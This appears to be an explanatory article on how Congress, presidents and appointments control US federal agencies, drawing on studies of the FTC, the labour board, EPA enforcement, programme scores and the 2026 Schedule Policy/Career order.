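Two theories are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observable data. Suppose the share of consumer cases that the subcommittee wants falls from 60 per cent to 30, and the FTC's actual share does the same. The FTC may have feared punishment, both may have responded to a shift in public opinion, or a new FTC chairman may have wanted 30 per cent anyway.

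The three explanations differ in what the FTC would do if only one thing changed. In this table, the FTC's share of consumer cases starts at 60 per cent, and each change is towards 30:

| Why the FTC agrees with the subcommittee | Only the subcommittee changes | Only public opinion changes | Only the FTC's chairman changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fears punishment | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| It follows public opinion | 60% | 30% | 60% |
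| Its chairman shares the subcommittee's views | 60% | 60% | 30% |

In the late 1970s all three changed within a few years, so the correlation alone cannot show which mattered.

If the FTC's chairman already agrees with the subcommittee, it also matters who chose the chairman. Weingast and Moran saw Pertschuk's appointment as the natural result of ten years of cooperation between the FTC and the Senate. The agreement that followed would have been a form of Senate control if senators had secured the appointment, but not if President Carter chose Pertschuk for his own reasons.

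A lack of hearings is equally ambiguous. Suppose a researcher considers control and abdication equally likely, and expects a year to pass without hearings 90 per cent of the time under control and 95 per cent of the time under abdication. After one such year, the probability of control falls only from 50 per cent to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or 49 per cent.

A committee's response to open defiance is more informative. If a controlling committee would punish defiance 80 per cent of the time and an uninterested one 10 per cent of the time, observing punishment raises the probability that the committee is in control from 50 per cent to 89 per cent. The events of 1979 and 1980 are therefore good evidence that Congress was able and willing to punish the FTC, but weaker evidence that fear of punishment had guided the FTC before then.

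A confrontation suggests that the agency misjudged its overseers. Suppose the FTC values a new rule at 10 and would lose 40 if Congress punished it. It should go ahead if the chance of punishment is below 25 per cent. A chairman who thinks the chance is 10 per cent when it is 60 per cent will go ahead and probably regret it. Weingast and Moran allowed for this when they suggested that Pertschuk might have been short-sighted. But if obedience, quiet and confrontation all count in favour of the theory, it needs another test that it could fail.

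It is also unclear whose wishes such a test should use. Members of Congress disagreed about the FTC even in 1980. One senator objected, according to the Congressional Record, that a ban on a current FTC action "strikes at the heart of the Commission's mandate". If the FTC had continued that action, it would have acted against the majority's wishes but in line with this senator's.

### Designs that can separate control from autonomy

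One approach is to study cases in which the agency and Congress openly disagreed. In 1975 the FTC cut back its investigations of the condominium industry, and Congress forced it to continue by giving it money that could be used only for that purpose. Congress clearly controlled the agency in this case, but Clarkson and Muris calculated that the case involved less than 0.2 per cent of the FTC's budget and said that almost nothing like it had happened until shortly before they wrote. The conflict over children's advertising is a larger example. Both cases show that Congress could prevail when it cared enough, but they do not show how often the FTC complied without open conflict.

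Researchers can also allow for the time that agency work takes. Suppose the FTC opens 20 cases a year and each takes three years. If it stops opening cases the day a hostile subcommittee takes over, it will still finish 20 a year for the next three years. A researcher who counts finished cases will think the agency ignored the subcommittee, so it is better to count newly opened cases.

The pace of new FTC rulemakings did not closely follow the subcommittee's turnover. After the first sixteen, the FTC began only three more by the end of 1978. The slowdown therefore started in 1976, when the old liberal subcommittee was still in place. The FTC may have slowed because it had as many proceedings as its staff could handle.

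Researchers can also look for a sudden change in the principal and compare the agency with a similar one whose principal did not change. If the FTC's activity fell by 30 per cent after a new subcommittee arrived, and the other agency's activity fell by 10 per cent, public opinion might explain 10 points of the FTC's fall and the new subcommittee might explain the other 20. The comparison works only if both agencies would otherwise have followed the same trend.

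Gellhorn informally compared the FTC with OSHA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which faced the same decline in public support but survived largely intact. The product safety commission answered to the same Senate subcommittee as the FTC, so the subcommittee's turnover cannot by itself explain the attack on the FTC. Gellhorn attributed the attack mainly to the proposal on children's advertising. But he also noted that the other two agencies had adapted to the new mood, and that adaptation could itself have been obedience.

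Changes in committee membership provide many more cases. *Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016), by the political scientists Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, uses decades of federal spending data to compare what the same member's constituents received when the member had a particular committee seat and when the member did not. This removes the effect of lasting differences between members. For example, members from farm states are more likely to join the agriculture committee and also more likely to represent people who receive farm aid. Seats on important committees brought little extra spending. The exceptions were the chairs of appropriations subcommittees, whose constituents received more money, but only from programmes under the chair's own subcommittee.

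This is evidence against the broad version of congressional dominance, in which agencies favour the members of their committees in general. It is compatible with a narrower version in which agencies respond to the few people who control their budgets. But a chair may have written the extra money into the spending bill, in which case the agency only carried out the law. Spending is also easier to trace to a member's constituents than a change in regulation. Similar designs can measure how agencies respond to presidents, because presidents' appointees take office on known dates.

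## Agencies with several principals: spatial models, enforcement records and history

Weingast and Moran treated one Senate subcommittee as the FTC's principal, and their critics replied that the House and the president mattered too. In spatial models, all of these principals have preferred policies on a single line, and an agency's freedom depends on how much they disagree.

### The safe range

Suppose soot limits run from 0, the weakest, to 10, the strictest. The House wants 2, the Senate 4 and the president 7, and all three must agree to overturn what the agency does. The agency can then set any limit from 2 to 7 without being overturned, because of the deadlock that McCubbins and colleagues described. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan (in work from 1989 and 1990) and Hammond and Knott (in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, 1996) considered what an agency will do if it can foresee the deadlock.

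An agency that wants a limit of 5 sets 5, and nobody can stop it. An agency that wants 9 sets 7, because if it set 8, the president would accept any new limit down to 6, and the three would agree on a limit from 6 to 7.

If the president's ideal limit moves to 3, the safe range shrinks to 2–4, and the agency that wants 5 has to settle for 4. Policy then changes although nobody has passed a law or held a hearing. Other changes in the principals' views have different effects:

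| House wants | Senate wants | President wants | Safe range | Agency that wants 5 sets | Agency that wants 9 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 2–7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2–9 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 2–7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2–4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2–6 | 5 | 6 |

A Senate that moves from 4 to 6 has no effect on either agency when the president wants 7, but raises the limit under both when the president wants 3. A researcher with data only from the first case would wrongly conclude that the Senate never matters.

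The range is narrower if Congress can override a veto. If two-thirds of each chamber want 6 or less, the president cannot protect a limit of 7, and the range ends at 6.

Committees can widen an agency's freedom. In a later model by Shipan, summarized in Wikisum's *Shipan*, a committee decides whether to send a bill to the floor, which then amends it to its own ideal policy. Suppose the committee's ideal is 4 and the floor's is 6. Any bill will end at 6, which the committee likes no better than 2, so it sends no bill as long as the agency keeps policy between 2 and 6. An agency that wants 2.5 can therefore set policy there, even though neither the committee nor the floor wants it. An agency that wants 9 has to settle for 6, because the committee would gain from sending a bill if policy were any higher.

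Shipan's model leaves out the veto, but presidents can also change what an agency wants by appointing a new head. If the safe range is 2–7, replacing a head who wants a limit of 5 with one who wants 7 raises the limit by 2. If the range is 2–4, the replacement changes nothing, because either head would set the limit at 4. Appointments should therefore matter most when the president and Congress disagree, provided the Senate confirms the nominee.

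### Overseers who leave the work to each other

Several principals can lose control of an agency even when they agree. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, modelled two committees that value the same project. For example, a Customs Service programme to check imported food could serve both the agriculture and the intelligence committees. Only the agency knows how much the project has to cost. Either committee can pay for an audit, but the other also learns the results.

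Suppose an audit always reveals the true cost. Knowing this is worth 30 to each committee, and the committee that carries out the audit gets publicity worth another 10. If the audit costs 50, neither committee will pay for it, because it is worth only 40 to the one that does, even though it is worth 70 to the two together. The same thing happens at any price between 40 and 70. Below 40 one committee does the audit, and above 70 it isn't worth doing. Gailmard concluded that Congress may neglect oversight in some conditions and do the right amount in others, so both sides of the old argument about its "neglected function" could be right.

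More reliable audits can make the committees worse off. Consider an example that ignores publicity, in which the truth is worth 100 to each committee and an audit costs 20 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A second audit raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 91 per cent. This is worth 21 to the committee that pays for it, which is more than the audit costs, so both committees audit and their joint gain is 182 − 40, or 142. If each audit succeeds 75 per cent of the time, a second one is worth less than 19 to the committee that pays for it, so only one committee audits and the joint gain falls to 150 − 20, or 130.

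The committees in this model also reward or punish the agency separately, for example with praise or hostile questions. As in Claar's model, when the committees don't know the agency's true costs, each asks for smaller savings than it would like, to discourage the agency from falsely reporting high costs. Neither committee considers how its lower demands harm the other. In a simple version, an agency with middling costs saves 100 if its overseers know those costs, 80 if it has one overseer who doesn't, and 60 if it has two who don't. A successful audit would bring savings back to 100.

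### The labour board

Moe (1985), in *Control and Feedback in Economic Regulation*, tested the influence of several principals at once on the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on complaints that employers or unions have broken labour law. Moe measured the balance the board struck between business and labour, and related it to presidents, congressional committees, courts, the board's staff, the parties who complained and the state of the economy. All of them had significant effects. The board moved towards labour when a Democrat replaced a Republican as president, and towards business when the opposite happened.

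Moe also found that board members, staff and complainants adjusted to one another. According to Wikisum, staff screen each complaint before the five board members vote. Unions file more complaints when they expect a friendly board, and the staff forward more of them.

This makes win rates misleading. Suppose a neutral board upholds 500 of 1,000 union complaints. A friendlier board would uphold 600 of the same 1,000, but its reputation would attract 400 weaker complaints, of which it would uphold 100. Unions would still win half their cases (700 of 1,400), even though the board was much more favourable to them.

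A win count also gives a routine case the same weight as one that changes the law. Bierman's *Reflections on the Problem of Labor Board Instability* described a board with a majority of Reagan appointees reversing earlier decisions "at a fast and furious pace". Each reversal counts as one case but affects many later ones.

Appointments were a more important means of influence over the board than money. Moe (1987), in *Interests, Institutions, and Positive Theory*, drew on interviews with people from the board, the White House, Congress, business and unions. The board's budget depended on a formula tied to its expected number of cases, and even most business participants seemed to want the board to work efficiently. Business and unions cared about how the members voted, which depended partly on appointments but not on the budget. Presidents were not free to appoint whom they liked, however.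 In 1972 President Nixon, who wanted the support of the Teamsters union, reappointed the liberal member John Fanning at its request. The Senate also limited presidents' choices, and according to Barudi (2024), it had not since 1956 confirmed a board with more than three members of the president's own party.

### Clean-air enforcement under Reagan

President Reagan took office in January 1981 and appointed opponents of regulation to run the EPA. In *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, Wood (1988) examined the agency's air pollution enforcement between 1977 and 1985. The statistical method he used accounts for the usual ups and downs in a data series, then estimates how far the series shifted after a known event.

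Wikisum's *Wood* describes two monthly series, one of monitoring and one of actions against polluters. Both kinds of activity are part of this timeline:

| Event | What followed |
|---|---|
| Reagan's inauguration, January 1981 | Activity rose at once and stayed high for several months, despite new leadership |
| Budget cuts for the 1982 financial year, which began in October 1981 | Activity fell |
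| Resignation of the EPA's head under pressure from Congress, March 1983 | Activity returned to its 1980 level and kept rising |

Wood concluded that elected officials have limited influence over an agency that has ample resources and is eager to use them, and that such an agency can even do the opposite of what they want. The early rise is the most striking evidence of resistance, though some of the rise could have come from cases started under President Carter. The long delay before activity fell is harder to explain that way.

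Annual data would hide this resistance. Suppose the EPA took 100 actions a month in 1980, 120 a month for the first nine months of 1981, and 40 a month through the end of 1982. The monthly averages for the three years are 100, 100 and 40. A researcher with only the annual data would see an agency that carried on as normal for a year and then obeyed. When Wood converted the real monthly data to annual data, the EPA likewise appeared very responsive to Reagan.

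The fall in activity after the budget cuts fits the safe-range model, because Congress and the president had both approved the cuts. Staff who wanted strict enforcement could no longer count on one principal to protect them from the other. By 1983 members of Congress were attacking Reagan's policy, and the staff had more freedom again. But budget cuts also leave fewer people to enforce the rules, so the drop does not prove that staff had accepted their principals' wishes.

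Capacity also matters when a president wants an agency to do more. Bednar (2025) found that agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish new rules, even after adjusting for presidential control and priorities. Presidents struggled to carry out their agendas in these agencies whether or not they had significant control over them. A president can therefore weaken enforcement by cutting staff, but cannot easily strengthen it by appointing a loyalist to an agency that lacks staff.

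### Seven agencies and five tools

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, applied similar methods to seven agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. They looked for shifts in each agency's output after new appointments, budget changes, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganizations. All seven agencies responded to politicians, and appointments were the most important tool.

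This result supports presidential influence but does not rule out congressional influence, since Wood and Waterman describe appointments as a power the president and Congress share. It also does not show that new appointees changed the minds of career staff. If a new agency head has to sign every lawsuit and signs fewer, the number filed falls even if the staff prepare as many as before.

The results may differ from those of the clean-air study because of how much an agency's head can decide alone. A head can refuse to sign lawsuits but cannot easily stop hundreds of inspectors from visiting factories. Timing may also explain the difference. The EPA got both new leaders and a smaller budget, but the monthly data show that activity fell only after the budget cut.

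All eight data sets cover the same change of president. The economy and public attitudes to regulation, among other things, changed at the same time, so the seven agencies are not seven independent tests. The result would be more convincing if the same tools had similar effects under a president who wanted stricter regulation.

Counts of enforcement actions also don't measure how much each action achieved. Suppose inspectors make 100 two-day visits, then 150 one-day visits under a new head. The count rises by half, but the time spent in factories falls by a quarter. Federal counts also omit what state regulators do. *The Principal-Agent Model and Regulatory Federalism* points out that Moe's study of the labour board and Wood's study of the EPA considered only whether federal officials responded to national politicians, not whether the states then followed. If the EPA made 50 fewer inspections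 and the states made 50 more, polluters might notice little difference.

Political influence is also hard to measure when principals push an agency in opposite directions, because their effects can offset each other. Andrew Whitford's *The Pursuit of Political Control by Multiple Principals* (2005) is about this kind of competition. Suppose a new agency head reduces enforcement by 30 actions a month, and a committee's hearings then raise it by 25. Someone who compared only the start and end of the period would see a fall of 5 and conclude that both principals were weak, even though each had changed enforcement substantially. Separating the two effects requires knowing when each principal acted.

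### Officials who lead their principals

Enforcement studies usually take the principals' wishes as given. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued from the history of federal departments in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries that officials can also change those wishes. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) opens in 1905 with Joseph Cannon, the powerful Speaker of the House, furious that Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, had defeated him. That year Congress transferred the national forests from the Interior Department to Agriculture, where Pinchot ran them.

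Carpenter argued that the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to make policy independently, while the Interior Department did not, because middle-level officials in the first two had built strong reputations and ties to many different groups. Their allies included farmers, academics and businesses, according to Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012). Bureau chiefs used this support to win new programmes such as parcel post and the agricultural extension service, often despite indifference or opposition in Congress.

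In the soot example, suppose the House wants 2, the president 3 and the Senate 4. An agency that wants 5 can go no higher than 4. If the agency persuades enough voters to support stricter limits to move the Senate's ideal to 6, it can set 5. A researcher who saw the Senate change first and the agency follow would credit the Senate with control, although the agency had caused the Senate's change.

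Rural free delivery, which brought mail to people's homes in the countryside, is the most disputed of Carpenter's cases. In 1890 about 41 million Americans, 65 per cent of the population, lived in rural areas, according to the Richmond Fed. They collected their mail from small local post offices, whose postmasters often owed their jobs to patronage. Wikisum's *Carpenter* reports that Carpenter traced three new postal programmes to the Post Office Department, not Congress. The department closed small post offices even when Republican supporters ran them, which Carpenter took as another sign of its autonomy.

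According to Wikisum, the political scientist Samuel Kernell replied that Carpenter's own evidence shows the Post Office acting as Congress's agent. Kernell argued that members of Congress wanted the small offices closed but preferred to hide their part in it. According to the history website Bunk, Kernell and Michael McDonald also argued that members gave up patronage willingly because voters wanted more services than the old system could provide.

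The first trials support Kernell, because at this stage Congress was pushing a reluctant department. NALC's *Rural delivery*, a history from the letter carriers' union, recounts that Representative Thomas Watson won $10,000 for an experiment, but the next postmaster general, Wilson Bissell, did not pursue it. Bissell said the service would need at least $20 million, which later proved to be guesswork. His successor agreed to a trial if Congress provided more money, and began one in October 1896 after Congress allocated $40,000. However, postmasters general were political appointees, and Carpenter's argument is about the officials below them, who may still have designed the service and built support for its expansion.

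### Combining the evidence

A researcher who looks at what the agency did before deciding what each principal wanted can fit the spatial model to almost any enforcement record. Such a researcher could explain the EPA's early resistance by assuming that Congress already opposed Reagan's policy, and its later retreat by assuming that Congress had come to support it. A fair test needs evidence of the principals' wishes from before the agency acted, such as votes or public statements.

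It also needs situations in which rival models make different predictions. Acs (2019) compared a model in which Congress alone can block an agency's decision with one in which Congress needs the president's help. Suppose the existing soot limit is 3, the House wants 2, the Senate wants 4, and both the president and the agency want 7. If Congress needs the president, the agency can set the limit at 7. If the two chambers can restore the old limit by themselves, the agency will stop at 5, because the Senate would prefer 3 to anything higher. A new limit of 5 would be evidence that Congress had power of its own, unless the agency had wanted 5 anyway.

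Dated enforcement records are better evidence than Carpenter's histories for shifts over a few months, because an agency has little time to change what its principals want. The records are less useful over decades, when officials can build alliances and voters can come to depend on a new service. Histories can trace that process, but they cover few agencies, and successful officials leave more to write about. Carpenter's comparison with the Interior Department reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

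The transfer of the forests is stronger evidence of leadership by officials than rural mail is, because one of the most powerful members of Congress opposed it and lost. But the transfer still required an act of Congress, so Pinchot had to win over a majority that could have refused, whereas the EPA's staff in 1981 kept up their enforcement without asking anyone's permission.

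## Political appointees: personnel evidence on loyalty and competence

Wood and Waterman found that appointments were the politicians' most important tool in the seven agencies they studied. To study how well agencies work after a president puts loyalists in charge, researchers match programmes and contracts to the officials who ran them.

The Pendleton Act of 1883 created a merit-based civil service to replace the practice of rewarding supporters with jobs. Presidents still fill between 3,000 and 4,000 posts, according to Vanderbilt University (2013). The Senate confirms the most senior appointees. Others hold political positions in the Senior Executive Service, a corps of 7,000 to 8,000 top managers, or work as confidential aides. Politicization is an increase in the number or reach of these appointees in an agency.

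### Why presidents choose loyalists

Moe's *The Politicized Presidency* (1985) explained why presidents want more political appointees. Voters hold the president responsible for what agencies do, but career officials often have a monopoly on information. Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2006), in *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence*, summarize Moe's view that these officials lack the loyalty and understanding a president needs. A loyal agency head can read the staff's files and has no reason to mislead the president, but one who is new to the field may be no better than the president at judging what the staff say.

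Suppose the president, like the legislature in the soot example, wants the limit to match the harm. A career official with a bias of 0.2 knows the harm exactly, so the president's expected loss is 0.040. A loyal appointee has no bias but knows nothing about the harm for the first year, when the expected loss is 0.083. After that, the appointee knows the harm exactly and the loss is zero. If the appointee leaves after 20 months, the average loss is 0.050, which is worse than with the career official. The appointee has to stay at least 25 months to do as well. If the career official's bias were 0.3, the appointee would be better from the first day. On this reasoning, presidents should choose loyalists where the career staff disagree with them most and where a newcomer can learn the work quickly.

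Appointees can also weaken the incentive for officials below them to acquire expertise. Suppose an official will acquire expertise only if the expected gain is at least 20, and expertise brings a 30 per cent chance of a senior post worth 100. The expected gain is 30, so the official acquires it. If the president reserves half of the senior posts for appointees, the expected gain falls to 15 and the official does not. Gailmard and Patty's model produces a similar result. The president may not notice the loss of expertise for years, and a successor may bear most of it.

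Presidents choose appointees for reasons besides control. *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* argues that patronage is an important one, and that politicization can make agencies harder for presidents to control. For example, a campaign worker who needs a job may be loyal but unable to get an agency to act.

### Programme scores

From 2002 to 2008, President George W. Bush's budget office graded almost every federal programme. Agency staff and budget examiners answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each one, which produced a score from 0 to 100. Results counted for half of the score, and purpose, planning and management for the rest. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, matched the scores of 614 programmes to the backgrounds of the 245 bureau chiefs who ran them:

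| | Career managers | Political members of the Senior Executive Service | Senate-confirmed appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 37% | 25% |
| Had managed in the private sector | 4% | 52% | 46% |
| Average months in post so far | 38 | 17 | 20 |
| Average programme score | 69.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 |

Appointees ran more expensive programmes, which may be harder to manage. After adjusting for budget, programme type and other differences, Lewis still found that appointees' programmes scored 5 to 6 points lower, a modest gap that is about enough to move a programme from the 10th percentile to the 5th.

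Previous work in the bureau was associated with a score 4 to 6 points higher, and ten more months in post was associated with an increase of 2 to 2.5 points. Private-sector experience made no measurable difference. Managers who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 15 points higher, out of 100, on the questions about a programme's purpose and design, but their total scores were no higher. Political experience may therefore help officials turn a president's wishes into a clear plan without helping them carry it out.

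Weak programmes might attract appointees, in which case the appointees would not be the cause of the low scores. In the web appendix to *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis tried to address this by predicting who would run a programme from political conditions, such as whether the country was at war when the programme began. The results did not differ significantly from the main estimates. This test is valid only if those conditions affect today's score solely through the choice of manager, and a programme that began in wartime may be hard to run for other reasons. Lewis also considered whether Republican appointees wanted some programmes to fail. If so, the gap in scores should have shrunk when he left out programmes created under full Democratic control, but it grew.

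The result depends on the measure of performance. The budget office also placed each programme in one of five categories, from "ineffective" to "effective", and Lewis found no significant difference between appointees and career managers on that scale.

Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, extended the data to 1,016 programmes and separated appointees who had worked for the president's campaign or party from the rest. Appointees in general again scored about 5 to 7 points below career managers, and those from the campaign or party scored a further 9 to 13 points lower. But only 16 managers had worked for the campaign or national party, eight of them on the campaign staff, so a few bad appointments could have produced much of this gap.

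Many officials distrusted the scores. In a survey of career executives who had taken part in the grading, only 18 per cent said the scores generally or almost always reflected real differences between programmes in their agency. Gallo and Lewis therefore repeated the analysis for agencies where more than half of these executives thought the scores reflected real differences at least sometimes, and found similar gaps. Programmes in conservative agencies also scored higher than those in liberal ones, either because they were better run or because the Bush administration's examiners favoured them.

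Comparing managers only within the same department reduced the campaign and party gap to between 4 and 6 points, and it was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Some departments may have had both weak programmes and more of these appointees. Gallo and Lewis thought it unlikely that a president would give the hardest programmes to the least qualified people. But a president might well send such people to programmes the White House cares little about, which could already have been weak.

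Neither study is conclusive, because examiners graded each programme only once, so no programme has scores under both a career manager and an appointee. Even a reliable estimate of the gap in scores would not show that a president had chosen badly, since the scores hardly measure whether policy moved towards what the president wanted.

### State revenue forecasts

Krause and colleagues measured competence by how closely state governments' revenue forecasts matched actual revenue, which does not depend on an examiner's opinion. They compared forecast errors across all 50 states from 1987 to 2002 according to how each state chose its budget director and the director's staff. The errors averaged 7.1 per cent.

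They expected a mix of politically chosen and career forecasters to work best. Politically chosen forecasters tend to be optimistic, because higher expected revenue makes room for new spending or tax cuts. Career forecasters tend to be cautious, because a shortfall causes trouble for them. If one group's estimate is 6 per cent too high and the other's is 4 per cent too low, the average of the two will be only 1 per cent too high.

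With other factors held constant, their estimates imply these average errors:

| Who chooses the budget director | Staff chosen outside the merit system | Staff hired on merit |
|---|---|---|
| Governor alone | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| Governor with some constraint, such as the legislature's approval | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Department head | 6.5% | 7.7% |

When the governor chose the director, merit staff did much better than other staff, and the difference is statistically clear. Among offices without merit staff, those whose director was chosen by a department head also did clearly better than those whose director was chosen by the governor. The evidence that an office can be too insulated is much weaker. Merit staff did slightly worse than other staff when a department head chose the director, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and directors chosen this way account for only 6 per cent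 of the observations.

States where revenue is hard to predict may also choose different personnel systems. Alaska's average forecast error was 24 per cent and Wisconsin's was under 3 per cent, and the difference probably has little to do with who hired the forecasters. Krause and colleagues looked at nine cases in which a state changed its system. They found no sign that revenue had been unusually volatile before the change, although in three cases it had been unusually hard to predict. Most states never changed their system, so the results rest mainly on comparisons between states. The results rule out biased grading, but they only partly rule out harder forecasting problems as an explanation for the pattern.

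### The same official under two presidents

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) used a stronger design, linking federal personnel records to voter registration files and following individual officials through a change of president. About 80 per cent of political appointees were Democrats under Clinton and Obama, compared with about 30 per cent under Bush and Trump. The party mix of the career service hardly changed when a new president took office, so at any time many career officials work for a president of the other party.

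Spenkuch and colleagues then examined 1.08 million contracts managed by 15,187 procurement officers, who buy services and building work for the government and monitor the suppliers. On average, contracts ran over budget by 18.6 per cent of their initial value. When the president belonged to the other party, an officer's contracts ran over by about 1 percentage point more. That increase is about 6 per cent of the average overrun; Spenkuch, Teso and Xu's 2021 draft had put it at 8 per cent.

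The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. It was concentrated in contracts of at least $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more. The number, size and expected difficulty of an officer's contracts did not change with the president's party, so differences in ability or in the assignment of work are unlikely explanations. This study therefore deals with the problem of weak programmes much better than the other three.

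Spenkuch and colleagues, however, measured how political disagreement affects career officials' performance and did not compare those officials with appointees. They think morale is the likely explanation. In a government survey, employees whose party held the White House reported more effort and a stronger commitment to their agency's mission. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers estimated each respondent's party from department, sex and minority status. Their contract data also omit the Department of Defense, and they could match only about two-thirds of all federal employees to a voter record.

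These findings give presidents some reason to want aligned staff. But a president who replaced a misaligned officer with an inexperienced loyalist could lose more than 1 per cent through mistakes. The loyalist would also be misaligned when the other party won, so keeping every officer aligned would require replacing officers after each change of party.

### Schedule Policy/Career and Schedule G

On 3 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that moved nearly 8,000 career posts into a class called Schedule Policy/Career. Employees in these posts lose the usual dismissal procedures and appeals, so agencies can remove them more or less at will (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). About 97 per cent of the posts are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. The government had earlier estimated that it might move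 50,000 posts, about 2 per cent of its workforce. Agencies had one week to reclassify their staff (Wagner 2026, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*).

The posts officially remain non-partisan career jobs, so the order gives appointees more power over senior staff without adding appointees. Schedule G, by contrast, is a class for political appointees. In October, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* that a good-government group had found the administration hiring people under Schedule G, although no regulation formally establishes it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, replied that an executive order had established the class and that OPM had issued guidance.

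The government's case for Schedule Policy/Career is close to Moe's. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, said officials may hold any political views, but agencies must be able to remove those whose views stop them from carrying out lawful orders. He also said there would be no loyalty tests or mass layoffs and that whistleblower protections would remain. Another official said the change would help presidents of either party equally.

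Democratic lawmakers, unions and public interest groups argue that the order will create a politicized patronage system. In terms of the models, insecure officials have less reason to acquire expertise. They also have less reason to be candid, since an agency head who can dismiss them at will may do so if they report that a favourite policy is failing. An agency could then become more obedient while the president learned less about what it was doing.

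Greater responsiveness to politicians also does not always serve voters. *Political Budget Cycles and the Civil Service* found that state highway spending rose and fell with elections under patronage but was smooth under civil service rules.

Opponents had already challenged the new class in federal court when Trump signed the order, and members of Congress had introduced bills to block it. By July, more than 50 Democratic lawmakers were asking which posts had moved, because the administration had published so little (Wagner 2026, *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*). Schedule F was the class's name in Trump's first term. In August, the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group, analysed job advertisements and found that agencies were listing new posts as in the class or planned for it (Wagner 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of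 Schedule P/C conversions*). These early findings show where the class is spreading, but not whether the officials in it perform better or worse.

### Data that could test the predictions

If the loyalty-competence models are right, agencies with many converted posts should follow a president's instructions faster but lose experienced staff and make more errors. The state forecasts suggest that the danger is greatest in agencies that combine a politically chosen head with career staff, as most federal agencies do. That arrangement was among the most accurate in the states, and making the staff's jobs less secure moves an agency towards the least accurate one. The comparison is loose, because Schedule Policy/Career keeps merit hiring and changes only how agencies can remove people.

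Researchers could compare the converted posts with those the government considered but did not convert. Suppose 8 per cent of officials in 8,000 similar unconverted posts leave in a year, and 10 per cent of those in the converted posts do. The difference of 160 people would be more than twice what chance would normally produce if officials decided independently. Researchers would need a list of the posts, and records from before June 2026 to check that officials in both groups had been leaving at the same rate. Comparing posts within the same agency and grade would also help, because the administration was shrinking the workforce and weakening other job protections at the same time.

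Dismissal records could test the government's claim that officials' political views do not matter. If agencies use the new power against poor performers, dismissals should be most common among officials with low ratings and unrelated to party. Voter registration files would provide another check after the presidency next changes parties. If the party mix in the converted posts then shifts as it does among appointees, presidents are treating these posts as political appointments.

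Candour is harder to measure, but forecasts would again help. If officials in converted posts become afraid to report bad news, their estimates of costs, revenues or completion dates should become more favourable to the president's policies than the results justify. Researchers could compare the errors in these estimates with those of similar offices whose staff kept their job protection.

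## Appropriations, riders and impoundment: evidence from control of money

Presidents can put loyal officials in charge of an agency, but the Constitution lets the Treasury pay out money only as Congress has provided by law. Congress can use these laws, called appropriations, to direct an agency, for example by changing its total funding, though Clarkson and Muris found this a crude way to influence the FTC.

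Congress can also divide the money among purposes. Copeland (2008), in *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions*, gives the example of the 2008 appropriations law, which reserved at least $3.5 million for the EPA to write a rule on reporting greenhouse gas emissions, with a draft due in nine months and the final rule in eighteen.

A limitation rider is a provision in an appropriations law that forbids an agency from spending money on a specified action. For example, a 1999 rider stopped the EPA from raising the fees that pesticide makers pay for safety tests.

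The appropriations committees publish reports explaining how they expect agencies to use the money. Only the text of the law is binding, as Copeland notes, but an agency has reason to follow a report by the committee that will write its next budget. Requests from individual members carry less weight. When budget cuts threatened to close air traffic control towers, members wrote letters to save the ones in their districts. MacDonald, with Russell Mills and Nicole Kalaf-Hughes, found that these letters gave members less influence than earmarks, which had reserved money for particular local projects.

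### Budget cuts as signals

Wood's study of clean-air enforcement could not show whether activity fell because the budget cut left too few staff or because managers took the cut as a warning. *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation* (Carpenter 1996) addressed this question with a statistical model of an agency that gradually adapts to the signals it receives. Carpenter found that presidents and congressional committees control agencies through the signals that budget changes send, not through the total resources they provide. But an agency's hierarchy filters these signals and slows its response.

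Suppose Congress cuts an agency's budget to signal that it wants 40 fewer enforcement actions a month. Each year, every level of management moves halfway from its current practice to what the level above now wants. An agency with one level will take 20 fewer actions a month after one year and 35 fewer after three. An agency with three levels will take only 5 fewer after one year and 20 fewer after three. If Congress withdraws the signal after the first year, the agency with three levels will never take more than 7.5 fewer actions a month.

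A researcher who checked after one year might therefore mistake a slow agency for a defiant one. Congress may make the same mistake and cut the budget again before the agency has finished responding to the first cut.

### What a rider can and cannot do

A rider avoids these delays because it names the action that must stop. It also leaves the agency's underlying statute unchanged, so the rider's sponsors don't have to renegotiate the compromise behind that statute. And it is part of a bill that has to pass. *Political Bargaining and the Timing of Congressional Appropriations* (Woon and Anderson 2012) points out that the government has no authority to spend money without some kind of spending law. A president who objects to a rider has to veto the whole bill and risk a shutdown.

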